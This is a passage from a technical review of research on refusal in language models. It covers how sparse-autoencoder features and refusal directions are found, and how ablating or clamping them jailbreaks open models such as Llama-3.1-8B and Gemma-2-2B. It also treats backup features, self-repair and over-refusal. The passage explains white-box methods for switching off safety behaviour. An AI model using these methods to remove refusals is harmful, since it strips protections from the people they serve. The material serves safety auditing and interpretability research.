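# Jailbreak-critical features: what feature-level interventions can and cannot guarantee in a safety audit

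## Refusal, jailbreaks and the features inside a model

Jailbreak-critical features are internal features of a language model that, when suppressed together, make the model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The name comes from *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025), a study of two open chat models. Safety auditors study these features because behavioural tests cover only the prompts that someone thought to try. Attackers can use the same knowledge to switch off the model's safeguards.

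A refusal is a response in which a chat model declines a request, usually with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Developers train models to refuse after the models have learned to predict text, by giving them examples of good answers and rewarding the answers that people or other models prefer. A jailbreak is any method of getting a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Many jailbreaks work through the wording of the prompt alone, while others need white-box access, the ability to read and change the model's weights and activations.

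The opposite failure is over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests. Safety teams often tighten their filters after a new jailbreak is published, and Prakash and colleagues point out that this can make over-refusal worse. Anyone who changes refusal by altering a model's internals faces the same trade-off and has to count both the harmful requests the model answers and the harmless ones it refuses.

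### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The numbers the model computes as it runs are called activations. They change with each prompt, while the model's weights, which are learned in training, stay the same.

Nearly all current chat models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ in two steps, leaving out some rescaling:

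$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The attention module, $\mathrm{Attn}$, moves information between tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron, $\mathrm{MLP}$, transforms the vector at each token separately. Since the outputs of both modules are added to the residual stream, the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A vector a researcher adds by hand enters the same sum, and later layers process it with the rest.

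### Why single features are hard to isolate

A neuron is a single number in a layer of the model. Some neurons rise when one particular concept is present, but many respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts and are called polysemantic. Suppressing a polysemantic neuron to stop a model from discussing weapons might also make its French worse.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small networks trained on artificial data. Overlapping features interfere with each other's readings.

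*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out a minimal case in which a network represents two features with a single number. The network adds 1 when feature A is present and subtracts 1 when feature B is present. A rule that reads a positive number as A and a negative number as B is right whenever at most one of them is present. When both are present, the contributions cancel and the rule detects neither. If each feature occurs independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^2$, so sharing the number causes few errors as long as the features are rare.

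Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arise even though the network has enough neurons for all its features. They also warn against assuming that every concept is represented by a straight line in activation space, since models appear to represent some concepts, such as the days of the week, as curves. Most research on refusal still treats a feature as a direction or unit in the activations that tends to represent one concept or function, because directions are easy to measure and change.

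### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train it on activations from one place in the model, often the residual stream at a chosen layer. It has an encoder and a decoder, and whatever the decoder fails to reproduce is the reconstruction error:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) \qquad \text{(encoder)}$$

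$$\hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}} \qquad \text{(decoder)}$$

$$e = h - \hat{h} \qquad \text{(reconstruction error)}$$

The activation $h$ might have a few thousand entries, and $z$ has many more, one for each feature in the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ sets most of those entries to zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, written $d_i$ below, is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i$ measures how active that feature is. The activation is then exactly

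$$h = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i + e$$

A common training objective adds two penalties, averaged over a large body of text:

$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first penalty grows with the reconstruction error and the second with the total activity of the features. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A high value gives a shorter but usually less accurate description of each activation.

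Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. They trained three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a given token. Some of the features would have been missed by examining single neurons. For 82 per cent of the features sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

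The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent in the error term. An auditor cannot infer from that figure how much of the model's behaviour depends on the error term, because a component's influence on behaviour need not match its share of the variance. Shi and colleagues review an experiment in which researchers swapped parts of the internal representations of two concepts. Swapping a component with only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance brought the second concept into the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped all the rest.

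An SAE's features also may not match the units that the model works with. Training the SAE to keep few features active can distort the features it learns. In the open model Gemma-2-2B, one SAE feature activated on words beginning with S but not on "short", where a narrower feature for that word activated instead. An auditor who read only the examples that activated the broader feature would have thought it reliable.

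### Changing features while the model runs

Researchers usually find features by ranking them on how closely their activity follows a behaviour, then intervene on those features. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) separates the two steps and finds that a feature with a higher discovery score does not necessarily have a larger effect when someone changes it. Researchers can measure that effect only by intervening.

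Most interventions on SAE features have the same form. The researcher encodes the activation, changes the entries of $z$ for a chosen set of features $S$ to obtain $z'$, decodes the result and adds the reconstruction error back:

$$\tilde{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z' + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + e = h + \sum_{i\in S}(z'_i - z_i)\,d_i$$

The model then continues from $\tilde{h}$ instead of $h$. Without the added error, the model would run on the SAE's imperfect reconstruction of $h$, and nobody could separate the effect of the edit from that of the reconstruction. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses this form with $z'_i = \alpha z_i$, where $\alpha$ below 1 suppresses the feature and $\alpha$ above 1 amplifies it.

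The right-hand side of the equation also shows two limits of the edit. It moves the activation only along the directions of the chosen features, so it does not affect any part of a behaviour that depends on $e$. Scaling a feature also has no effect if its activation is zero.

Three kinds of intervention recur in the literature. Ablation sets the chosen features to zero, $z'_i = 0$. Clamping holds a feature at a chosen value $c$, so $z'_i = c$ whatever the prompt. Steering adds a chosen vector $v$, scaled by $\beta$, to the activations, $\tilde{h} = h + \beta v$. The vector can be the direction of an SAE feature or come from a method that doesn't use an SAE. Clamping makes a larger change the further the feature is from $c$, while this kind of steering makes the same change every time. Some authors call clamping "feature steering".

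Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature that responds to errors in computer code. When they clamped it to a high value on a correct program, the model predicted an error message that the program would not have produced. When they clamped it to a negative value on a faulty program, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the fault. The feature therefore influenced what the model wrote as well as responding to errors.

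Suppressing a set of features tests whether refusal depends on that set. Activating the set on a request that the model would otherwise answer tests whether the set is enough to produce refusal. Neither result implies the other. If either of two features can trigger refusal by itself, activating one produces a refusal, but suppressing only that one changes nothing because the other still triggers refusal. A feature may therefore be involved in refusal even if suppressing it has no effect. Activation tests can also mislead, because setting a feature far above any value it reaches in normal use may force a refusal by a route that the model hardly ever uses.

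A drop in the refusal rate means little until someone has checked that the new answers are coherent and do what the request asked, because a model too damaged to form sentences also produces no refusals.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and identified a refusal direction in each, the average difference in activations between prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. In an earlier post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), the same researchers had left open whether the direction represents refusal or something like harm or danger, and whether future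 models would have one. Later studies, such as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), have found several refusal directions.

### Five claims that an intervention might support

People may conclude far more from a successful intervention than the experiment shows. They might use it to support five claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is *relevance*, which means that changing the features changes the behaviour on the tested prompts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) defines such an effect as an average over a stated set of inputs and a stated way of intervening, so changing either can change the result. A claim of relevance also needs a control, since damaging a network at random changes its behaviour as well. The survey by Shi and colleagues includes an experiment with a good control, in which a classifier of people's professions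 had learned to rely on gender. When the researchers ablated the features that a person had judged unrelated to profession, accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 24.4 to 76.0 per cent. Ablating the same number of random features left it at 24.4 per cent.

*Specificity* means that the intervention changes little else. This is hard to achieve because features overlap, so pushing along one feature's direction also shifts the readings of others. Finding the right features does not prevent such side effects. In a study of image generators that Shi and colleagues discuss, researchers correctly located a concept they wanted to erase, but suppressing it left visible flaws in 43 to 61 per cent of the images, compared with 1 or 2 per cent for the unedited generators. For refusal, evidence of specificity has to cover responses to harmless requests, general ability and text quality, measured at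 the same intervention strength that produced the intended effect.

A set of features is a complete bottleneck for a behaviour if the model has no other internal route to it. The relevance test cannot establish this *completeness*, because the model may have routes that the tested prompts did not use. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing need not capture everything in the model that represents refusal. Another route could lie in the reconstruction error, the part of the model's activity that the features leave out. When researchers deleted the residual stream's error terms from a network of SAE features, the network's performance dropped severely, so some of the behaviour had been passing through those terms. Evidence for completeness has to come from searching for other routes, and its strength depends on how thorough the search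 was.

A change is *robust* if it holds on new inputs, under attack and after further training. Each condition needs a separate test. Tests on new prompts of the same kind measure how well the change holds on average, but an attacker looks for the rare prompt on which it fails. Further training alters the weights that produce the features, so an intervention tuned to the old model may no longer act on the intended features in the new one.

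The last claim, *removal*, is that the model no longer has the underlying knowledge or ability. Refusal gives no evidence of removal. The models in the 2024 experiments produced harmful content once the refusal direction was missing, and they had been taught nothing new, so they must already have had the knowledge. Unlearning aims at removal by changing a trained model so that it no longer has some piece of knowledge or ability. Ablation and clamping while the model runs don't change the weights, so a person with white-box access can run the model without the edit. To support a claim of removal, testers must try and fail to bring the knowledge back, using both white-box access and further training.

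## How the features behind refusal are found

The SAE dictionary for a single layer can hold tens of thousands of features, and a refusal might depend on any combination of them. Since nobody can ablate every combination, researchers shortlist features using a score that is quick to compute, then ablate only those. Prakash and colleagues searched for refusal features this way in the chat versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-2B.

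The first stage of the search collects features that point in roughly the same direction as refusal. The second discards those that hardly affect the start of the model's answer, and the third adds features that interact with the ones already found.

### Collecting features close to the refusal direction

Prakash and colleagues computed the refusal direction $v$ with the method of Arditi and colleagues, then compared it with the direction $d_i$ of each SAE feature, using the cosine similarity

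$$\cos(v,d_i)=\frac{v\cdot d_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between a feature's direction and the direction $v$ is 1 when the two coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. If removing $v$ stops a model from refusing, features that point along $v$ are a sensible place to look for the cause.

In both models, activations on harmful prompts resembled $v$ more closely than activations on harmless prompts did, even in early layers. The resemblance increased with depth up to the layer where the researchers had measured $v$. They inferred that a small part of the network produces refusal and that later layers amplify it. The same pattern could arise if many features each contributed a little, so it supports searching several layers more than it supports expecting a small circuit.

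For each harmful prompt, the researchers ablated the features closest to $v$, adding more until the model complied. The number they could ablate was limited, because ablating too many made the model produce broken text. They used a classifier trained to detect harmful answers to decide whether the model had complied. Checking for stock refusal phrases instead would have missed refusals worded differently and counted broken text as compliance.

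Cosine similarity doesn't measure whether a feature is active, so the shortlist can include inactive features, which add nothing to the edit. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAEs in a small artificial network, warns that a dictionary can contain a feature with the right direction that the encoder never activates when the concept is present.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features best aligned with a direction are also the ones that most affect a model's answers. They told the chat version of Gemma-2-9B to give deceptive true-or-false answers and studied a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Removing the whole direction changed the model's answer on 18.1 per cent of statements. Ablating the 16 features best aligned with it changed the answer on 6.1 per cent, compared with 0.8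 per cent for 16 random features. Another set of 16, chosen for activity as well as alignment, changed the answer on 17.6 per cent, and only 3 of its features were also among the 16 best aligned. If refusal works similarly, a shortlist based on alignment will do better than a random one, but it will include many features with little influence and miss some influential ones.

### Pruning the shortlist

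When ablating a set of features makes a model comply, some of those features may have had no effect. Generating and judging a full answer for every subset would take too long, so Prakash and colleagues used a quicker measure, the probability that the answer begins with "I". Arditi and colleagues had found that this probability closely tracks jailbreak success, because these models often begin refusals with "I".

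Pruning starts with all the shortlisted features suppressed. The procedure then stops suppressing a small random group of them and measures the relative change in the probability of "I". For example, it keeps a group that moves the probability from 0.10 to 0.30 and discards one that moves it only from 0.10 to 0.101. The researchers repeated the pruning with different random groupings and kept only the features that survived every time.

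They call the result a minimal set, but the procedure does not guarantee the smallest possible one. A feature with no effect can survive if it shares a group with an influential one, although this is unlikely to happen in every repetition. The measure counts changes in either direction, so the final set can include features that make "I" less likely.

A bigger concern is that the opening word depends on how a model refuses as well as whether it refuses. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) ablated harm-related features late in Gemma-2-9B, and answers that had begun "I cannot provide instructions" became warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". The probability of opening with "I" would fall in such a case, even though the model still refused.

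*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the related example of a feature that promotes the word "As", a common opening for a refusal. The feature was active in every refusal but also in 49 per cent of the wrong answers. Of the features that make up the refusal direction, it was the only one the researchers tested by intervention. Pruning by the first word may therefore favour features that promote the opening of a refusal over features that help determine whether the model refuses. But this pruning does not inflate the number of successful jailbreaks, because the classifier scores the content of the answer.

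### Results on 861 harmful prompts

Prakash and colleagues ran the search on 861 harmful prompts. They compared the features it found with random features and with features chosen by an older method.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered with no ablation | 71 | 4 |
| Distinct features left after pruning | 110 | 2,538 |
| Prompts answered after ablating these features | 70% | 33% |
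| Prompts flipped by ablating random active features | 0 | 5 |
| Highest rate with the older method | 7% | 10% |

The figures of 71 and 4 are counts of prompts, although the paper lists them as attack success rates, which it defines as fractions. The version that Prakash and colleagues published in March 2026 in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI has the same heading. Out of 861 prompts, the counts come to about 8 per cent for Llama and 0.5 per cent for Gemma. If the 70 per cent for Llama includes the prompts it answered without ablation, ablation accounts for about 62 percentage points.

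The search ran separately for each prompt and added features until the model complied, so the rates mainly measure how often the search succeeded. They do not measure how well one fixed set of features would work on new prompts. The figures of 110 and 2,538 count the distinct features found across all the prompts.

Gemma's total is 23 times Llama's, which might mean that refusal is more spread out in Gemma. Part of the difference probably comes from the search. Llama began to produce broken text with a much smaller shortlist than Gemma did, so the researchers had fewer candidates for Llama.

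For the random control, they ablated the same number of features on each prompt as the search had selected, chosen at random from the active ones. This flipped no prompts in Llama and 5 in Gemma, so removing just any active features does not explain the main result. A stricter control would also match the random features to the selected ones in strength, since the selected set might have a larger effect partly because its features are more active. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) used such a control for tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt, drawing random features that were active about as often and as strongly as the selected ones. On one task, ablating 9 selected features cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while ablating the matched random features left it at 93.6 per cent on average.

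O'Brien and colleagues (2024) developed the older method for Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini. It selects features that are active on a minimum number of tokens in a harmful prompt. Its best result for Llama, 7 per cent, is slightly below the 8 per cent of prompts that Llama answered with no ablation, so it may have had no effect there. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method because Prakash and colleagues used only its first step and left out the second, which clamps the features to positive values and filters them further.

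Ablation also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers measured this by cross-entropy loss, which rises as a model gives less probability to the correct next token. On a broad collection of documents, Llama's loss rose from 2.46 to 3.35, so the probability it gave to the correct token fell by a factor of about 2.4 on a typical token. Removing the refusal direction alone left the loss at 2.46. Gemma's loss rose only from 3.40 to 3.55. Llama's increase is large enough to suggest that the ablations disrupted much more than refusal, although Prakash and colleagues describe the increase in loss as slight.

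Khindkar and Povarova found a more selective effect in Gemma-2-9B. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as requests to reveal its hidden instructions. For each kind of refusal, they chose a set of features that were more active on those prompts than on ordinary questions. Ablating the harm-related set cut refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 55 per cent and left refusals of questions about the model at 100 per cent. Ablating the set for questions about the model cut those refusals to 35 per cent and left refusals of harmful requests at 95 per cent. Ablating random features had no effect on either kind of refusal.

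These percentages come from only 10 to 20 prompts per category, and they partly reflect how replies were worded rather than how fully Gemma complied. When a second language model rated compliance on a scale from 0 to 5, ablating the harm-related features raised the average by only 0.85 points. For questions about the model itself, many outright refusals became evasive replies, and the average rose by 0.20 points, too little to rule out chance.

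### Why so many labels mention punctuation or programming

Prakash and colleagues interpreted the features using labels from Neuronpedia, a website that describes SAE features. A language model writes each label after reading the passages that activate the feature most. The researchers report that most of the features in both models concern programming or punctuation, and a smaller group relates to harm and violence.

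The researchers' detailed count for Llama supports a weaker statement, that punctuation and programming account for about half of the features they could classify but only 24 per cent of the total. Of the 110 features, 22 have labels about punctuation and 4 about programming. Another 7 concern harm, violence or safety, 7 concern sexual themes, and 11 concern morality, guidance or uncertainty. The remaining 59 did not fit any of these groups. The researchers sorted Gemma's much longer list by keyword and found 436 features for programming, 182 for law, 76 for harm, violence or safety, and 41 for punctuation.

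An auditor who searched the dictionary for labels about harm would have missed most of the features in either list. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the text used to generate the labels may have been unsuitable, or that the features may represent general grammatical structure.

The first explanation is plausible because the labels come from a broad collection of documents, while the experiments use chat requests. Chat software wraps each request in special markers, and the tokens just after the request are important for refusal. A feature that responds to code syntax on web pages might also respond to these markers and help produce a refusal.

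In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that features can take on new roles in this way. They trained SAEs on base models, which have learned to predict text but not to act as assistants, and applied them to the chat versions. The SAEs still described the activations well, leaving only 7 to 8 percentage points more of the variance unexplained. But on tokens where the base and chat activations differed substantially, the two models used largely different features from the same SAE.

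The researchers then looked for features in Gemma-2-2B that were more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Of the top 64 in the chat model, only 5 were also in the top 64 for the base model. When they combined the chat model's 64 features into an approximate refusal direction and removed it from the chat model, the share of safe answers to harmful prompts fell from 100 to about 10 per cent. Removing an approximate direction built from the base model's 64 features reduced it only to about 70 per cent. Existing features had apparently taken on a role in refusal during chat training. A label based on ordinary documents could therefore describe a feature's old role correctly but omit the new one. Galichin and colleagues did not directly test this explanation for the labels.

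The choice of dictionary may also affect which features the search finds. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a report on a small Qwen chat model, found that an SAE trained on web text could not rebuild the refusal direction from a few interpretable features. An SAE trained on chat data did better. If a dictionary has no single feature for refusing, the search has to combine several partial features, whose labels may seem unrelated to harm. This could also lengthen the list of critical features.

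Some features may have survived the pruning by accident. Researchers could test this by relabelling the features using chat transcripts that include harmful requests, then ablating only those that still appeared to concern punctuation. If the model still refused harmful requests, those features probably survived by accident.

### Whether a feature that tracks a behaviour also controls it

Other studies choose refusal features by their activity instead of their direction. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selects features that are active often and strongly while the model writes a refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* ranks features by how much more often they are active on harmful prompts the model refuses than on harmless prompts it answers, then tests them by intervention. Both papers measure this activity while the model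 runs normally.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) examines what such scores can reveal about interventions. In one example, Gemma-2-9B assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". An observational method had ranked 39 features for this kind of question. Ablating the top-ranked feature left the probability almost unchanged, at 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, despite being a much smaller edit. The researchers chose the example afterwards as an illustration, so it does not show how common such cases are.

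They define the *intervention attribution* of an edit as

$$\alpha=\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(h)\cdot\nabla F(h)\right]$$

Here $F(h)$ is a number that measures the model's output, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. The edit changes the activation from $h$ to $h+\Delta(h)$, and the gradient $\nabla F(h)$ shows how fast $F$ changes as the activation moves in each direction. The dot product of the gradient and the edit estimates the edit's effect on $F$ for one prompt, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts. Ablating feature $i$ at one token gives $\Delta(h)=-z_i d_i$.

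Observed activations and outputs cannot determine $\alpha$ in general, because an intervention can move the activation in a direction in which it never varied during the observations. Let $h_1$ be one observed activation and $\zeta$ a direction at right angles to every difference between observed activations. Then the two functions

$$F(h)\quad\text{and}\quad F(h)+\zeta\cdot(h-h_1)$$

give the same output for every observed activation, but their slopes along $\zeta$ differ.

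Suppose an activation has two entries and a researcher has seen only $(0,0)$, with output 0, and $(1,0)$, with output 1. The output might equal the first entry, or the first entry plus five times the second. Both rules fit the data, but raising the second entry by 1 has no effect under the first rule and adds 5 to the output under the second.

Real models are much closer to this example than one might expect. The experiments compared at most eleven prompts at a time, while the activations had hundreds or thousands of entries. Nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the range of variation the prompts produced. More prompts would widen that range, but would help only if they varied the activation in the directions the intervention uses.

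Someone with white-box access can avoid the problem by computing the gradient. A single backward pass, the calculation developers use to train a network, gives the slope in every direction at once. The result therefore limits what people can infer from recorded activations, but they can still measure the effect of an intervention.

### Three reasons why predictions from observation fail

To see why observation misleads, Guo, Li and Chen used a linear probe, a regression that predicts the output from a feature's activity. Multiplying the slope of the regression by the average size of an edit gives the change $\rho$ that the probe would predict. The error in this prediction has three parts:

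$$\rho-\alpha=s+c-e$$

The term $s$, the Stein residual, arises because a regression measures the slope between prompts, while an edit's effect depends on the slope at each prompt. If the output is $x^3$ and the observed values of $x$ are $-1$ and $1$, the line between the two points has slope 1. The curve has slope 3 at both points, so the probe underestimates the effect of a small change.

The omitted-variable term $c$ arises because features vary together. Suppose two features always have the same activation but only the second affects the output. A probe on the first will show a strong relationship with the output, but changing the first feature alone will not change the output. For example, a feature that detects weapons might closely track refusals even if another feature causes them.

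The edit-gradient covariance $e$ arises when an edit is larger on the prompts where the model is also more sensitive. This happens with ablation, which removes more when a feature is more active, but not with steering that adds the same vector on every prompt. Suppose the output is $x^2/4$, and $x$ is 0 on one prompt and 2 on another. Setting $x$ to zero changes nothing on the first prompt, but on the second it changes $x$ by $-2$, where the slope is 1. The attribution is $-1$, while the probe's prediction is $-1/2$.

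In the last example, the actual average effect of the ablation is $-1/2$, as the probe predicts, because the slope flattens as $x$ falls towards zero. Attribution misses this flattening because it assumes that the slope at the starting point holds for the whole edit, so researchers have to check it against real interventions.

Guo, Li and Chen ran this check on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, choosing antonyms and doing arithmetic, but none involved refusing requests. They ablated one feature at a time and checked whether each method had correctly predicted if the answer would become more or less likely. Where the ablation had any effect, the gradient's prediction was correct in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The probe's was correct in 17 to 35 per cent.

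The probe did worse than a coin toss mainly because it often predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. It read only the last token before the answer, so it missed features that were active earlier in the prompt. Probes that averaged over the whole prompt largely solved this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16 to 54 per cent of cases.

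The researchers also used gradients to choose sets of features. They compared sets of up to ten features on prompts not used for selection, in 28 combinations of model and task. The sets chosen by attribution had a larger effect than those chosen by correlation or probe slope in all 28. They also did better in 23 of the 28 than sets chosen by the method from the Turkish example, which allows for features that vary together, but the average advantage was too uncertain to show which method is better in general.

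The gradient is least reliable for predicting the effects of large edits. When the researchers steered by five times a feature's highest observed activity, the predicted effect was wrong by more than half for most of the features chosen by that observational method. Strong clamping of refusal features could involve edits of similar size.

Tiwari and colleagues scored features by the size of the gradient alone, and the 16 with the steepest gradients changed only 5.4 per cent of answers. This seems to contradict the results above, but the attribution of an ablation also includes the feature's activity $z_i$, so an inactive feature scores zero however sensitive the model would be to it. In the same experiment, features that ranked highly on both gradient and alignment changed 12.1 per cent of answers.

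Counting inactive features as irrelevant can exclude features that matter for refusal. Prakash and colleagues found that some jailbreak-critical features were inactive on the same prompts where suppressing them mattered. An attribution calculated while the model runs normally would give these features a score of zero.

### Which claims the evidence supports

Prakash and colleagues give good evidence that the features they shortlisted are relevant to refusal. They chose the features by an observational score but then ablated them, which changed far more answers than ablating random features did. The results of Guo, Li and Chen therefore cast doubt on whether the shortlist contains the features that matter most, but not on the measured effect of the ablations.

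The evidence that these features have specific effects is mixed. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating the features for one kind of refusal had little effect on the other, but the sample was small. In Llama, the intervention also made ordinary text prediction worse, which counts against a specific effect.

The search has not been shown to find every feature behind refusal, because its first two stages covered only features near a single direction and failed on 30 per cent of the prompts in Llama and 67 per cent in Gemma. These failures might mean that refusal also works through other pathways, or that the search missed features on the pathways it examined.

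Prakash and colleagues did not test robustness. They used the same prompts to find features and to measure their effects, and they left other jailbreak methods, such as role play, to future work. The ablations also did not remove the models' knowledge of how to write harmful answers.

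## Backup features and multiple refusal directions

Suppressing one feature at a time can make an important feature look irrelevant, because another feature may take over its role. Suppose feature $a$ has an activation of 1 on harmful requests, and feature $b$ becomes active only when $a$ falls:

$$b=\max(0,\,1-a),\qquad \text{refusal strength}=a+b$$

| Features ablated | $a$ | $b$ | Refusal strength |
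|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only $a$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only $b$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A backup feature is silent in normal runs and becomes active when other features are suppressed. If one of two features, $b$, is a backup for the other, a researcher who ablated each separately would conclude that neither matters. Recording activity only in normal runs would miss $b$ entirely.

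### Self-repair and the hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements, such as which sport a named person plays. For each layer, the researchers calculated how much its output directly raised the score of the model's preferred next word. They then replaced that output with one from a different prompt and measured how far the score fell. Without compensation, the fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, since replacing the output can also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller.

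*The Hydra Effect* found that after one attention layer was ablated, later layers restored part of the leading word's lost score. A later attention layer contributed more, which the paper calls the hydra effect, and some late MLP layers that normally lower the score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Earlier researchers had seen backup attention heads in the small model GPT-2 and suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. The model in *The Hydra Effect* had been trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require it.

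*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied backup attention heads in GPT-2 on sentences where the model has to name the right one of two people. Removing the main heads raised the contribution of the known backups from 0.57 to 1.68, and the model's margin in favour of the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Blocking the backups' increase removed this compensation, which is good evidence that the backups caused it.

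The output can also seem to recover from an ablation when nothing has replaced the ablated feature. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the output and a later component subtracts 0.7 times whatever the feature added. Ablating the feature removes both contributions, so the output falls by only 0.3. *The Hydra Effect* describes late MLP layers whose opposition weakens in this way. Setting a component to zero can also push activations far outside their normal range (*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026), so changes in later layers might be side effects of an abnormal input.

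Layers often oppose each other even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's output in five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma. When they doubled one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer sometimes added a vector in the missing direction, mostly early in the network. They caution that such extreme conditions never occur in normal use, and that the added vector may have a separate cause.

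### Silent features in Llama and Gemma

Prakash and colleagues found possible backups among individual refusal features. Of the 110 critical features in Llama, 77 were inactive on prompts for which the search had selected them, as were 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma. Ablating the full sets flipped 70 per cent of prompts in Llama and 33 per cent in Gemma, or about 603 and 284 prompts. When the inactive features were left out of the ablation, those numbers fell to 372 and 103. The inactive features were therefore needed for roughly 38 per cent of the successes in Llama and 64 per cent in Gemma.

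The researchers say the only plausible explanation is compensation, in which ablating the active features allows the silent ones to switch on and preserve refusal. Part of this follows from how ablation works, since ablating a feature has an effect only if the feature is active somewhere in the run. But the silent features might have been active even without the other ablations. The researchers checked activity on the prompt, and a feature that is silent on the prompt could still be active while the model writes its answer.

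One step in their follow-up analysis makes this possibility harder to dismiss. They ablated only the inactive features and discarded the prompts on which this had no effect. Removing a pure backup $b$ alone changes nothing, so if the paper describes this step accurately, they kept the prompts that fit the backup explanation least well.

The silent features might also affect the quality of the text more than the refusal. Ablating the active features could damage the activations and switch on silent features that make the text incoherent, and the classifier would not count incoherent text as a jailbreak. Ablating those silent features as well would then produce a readable harmful answer, which the classifier would count. Prakash and colleagues show a case in which the model returned to a safe answer, but they do not report how many of the lost jailbreaks became refusals and how many became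 nonsense.

In Llama, 74 per cent of the silent features became active on system tokens, the fixed text around the user's request, and about 97 per cent of those did so on the first token. Each token in these models can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so nothing computed at the first token can depend on the request. Features that switch on there must be reacting to the ablation rather than detecting harm by a second route, although they can still affect later tokens and may change refusal. In Gemma, the features switched on across a wider range of tokens, and the first token accounted for 16 per cent.

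Activating the features gave clearer evidence of compensation in Gemma than in Llama. Clamping them to positive values on the first token made Gemma describe meditation as potentially harmful and, at higher values, refuse to discuss it. Llama repeated the word "no" and then lost coherence. Gemma's silent features can therefore push the model towards refusal, although the test used only five harmless requests.

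The random control in the original experiment used only active features. A better control would test whether other silent features have the same effect as the supposed backups. Researchers could ablate the same active set, find all the features that switch on as a result, and compare the supposed backups with a random selection of the others.

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) gives evidence that some features keep others inactive, as $a$ does to $b$ in the example. Amplifying the features that suppress a safety feature reliably deactivated it and led the model to comply. But the same experiments are evidence against full redundancy, because removing any one of the safety features could be enough to end refusal. Restoring a single feature to its original level brought refusal back on only 27 of 182 prompts in Gemma-2-2B, so one feature was often necessary but not sufficient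 for refusal.

### Searching for features that interact

The third stage of the search by Prakash and colleagues looks for features that interact with those already found. It uses a factorization machine, a statistical model that makes predictions from single inputs and from pairs:

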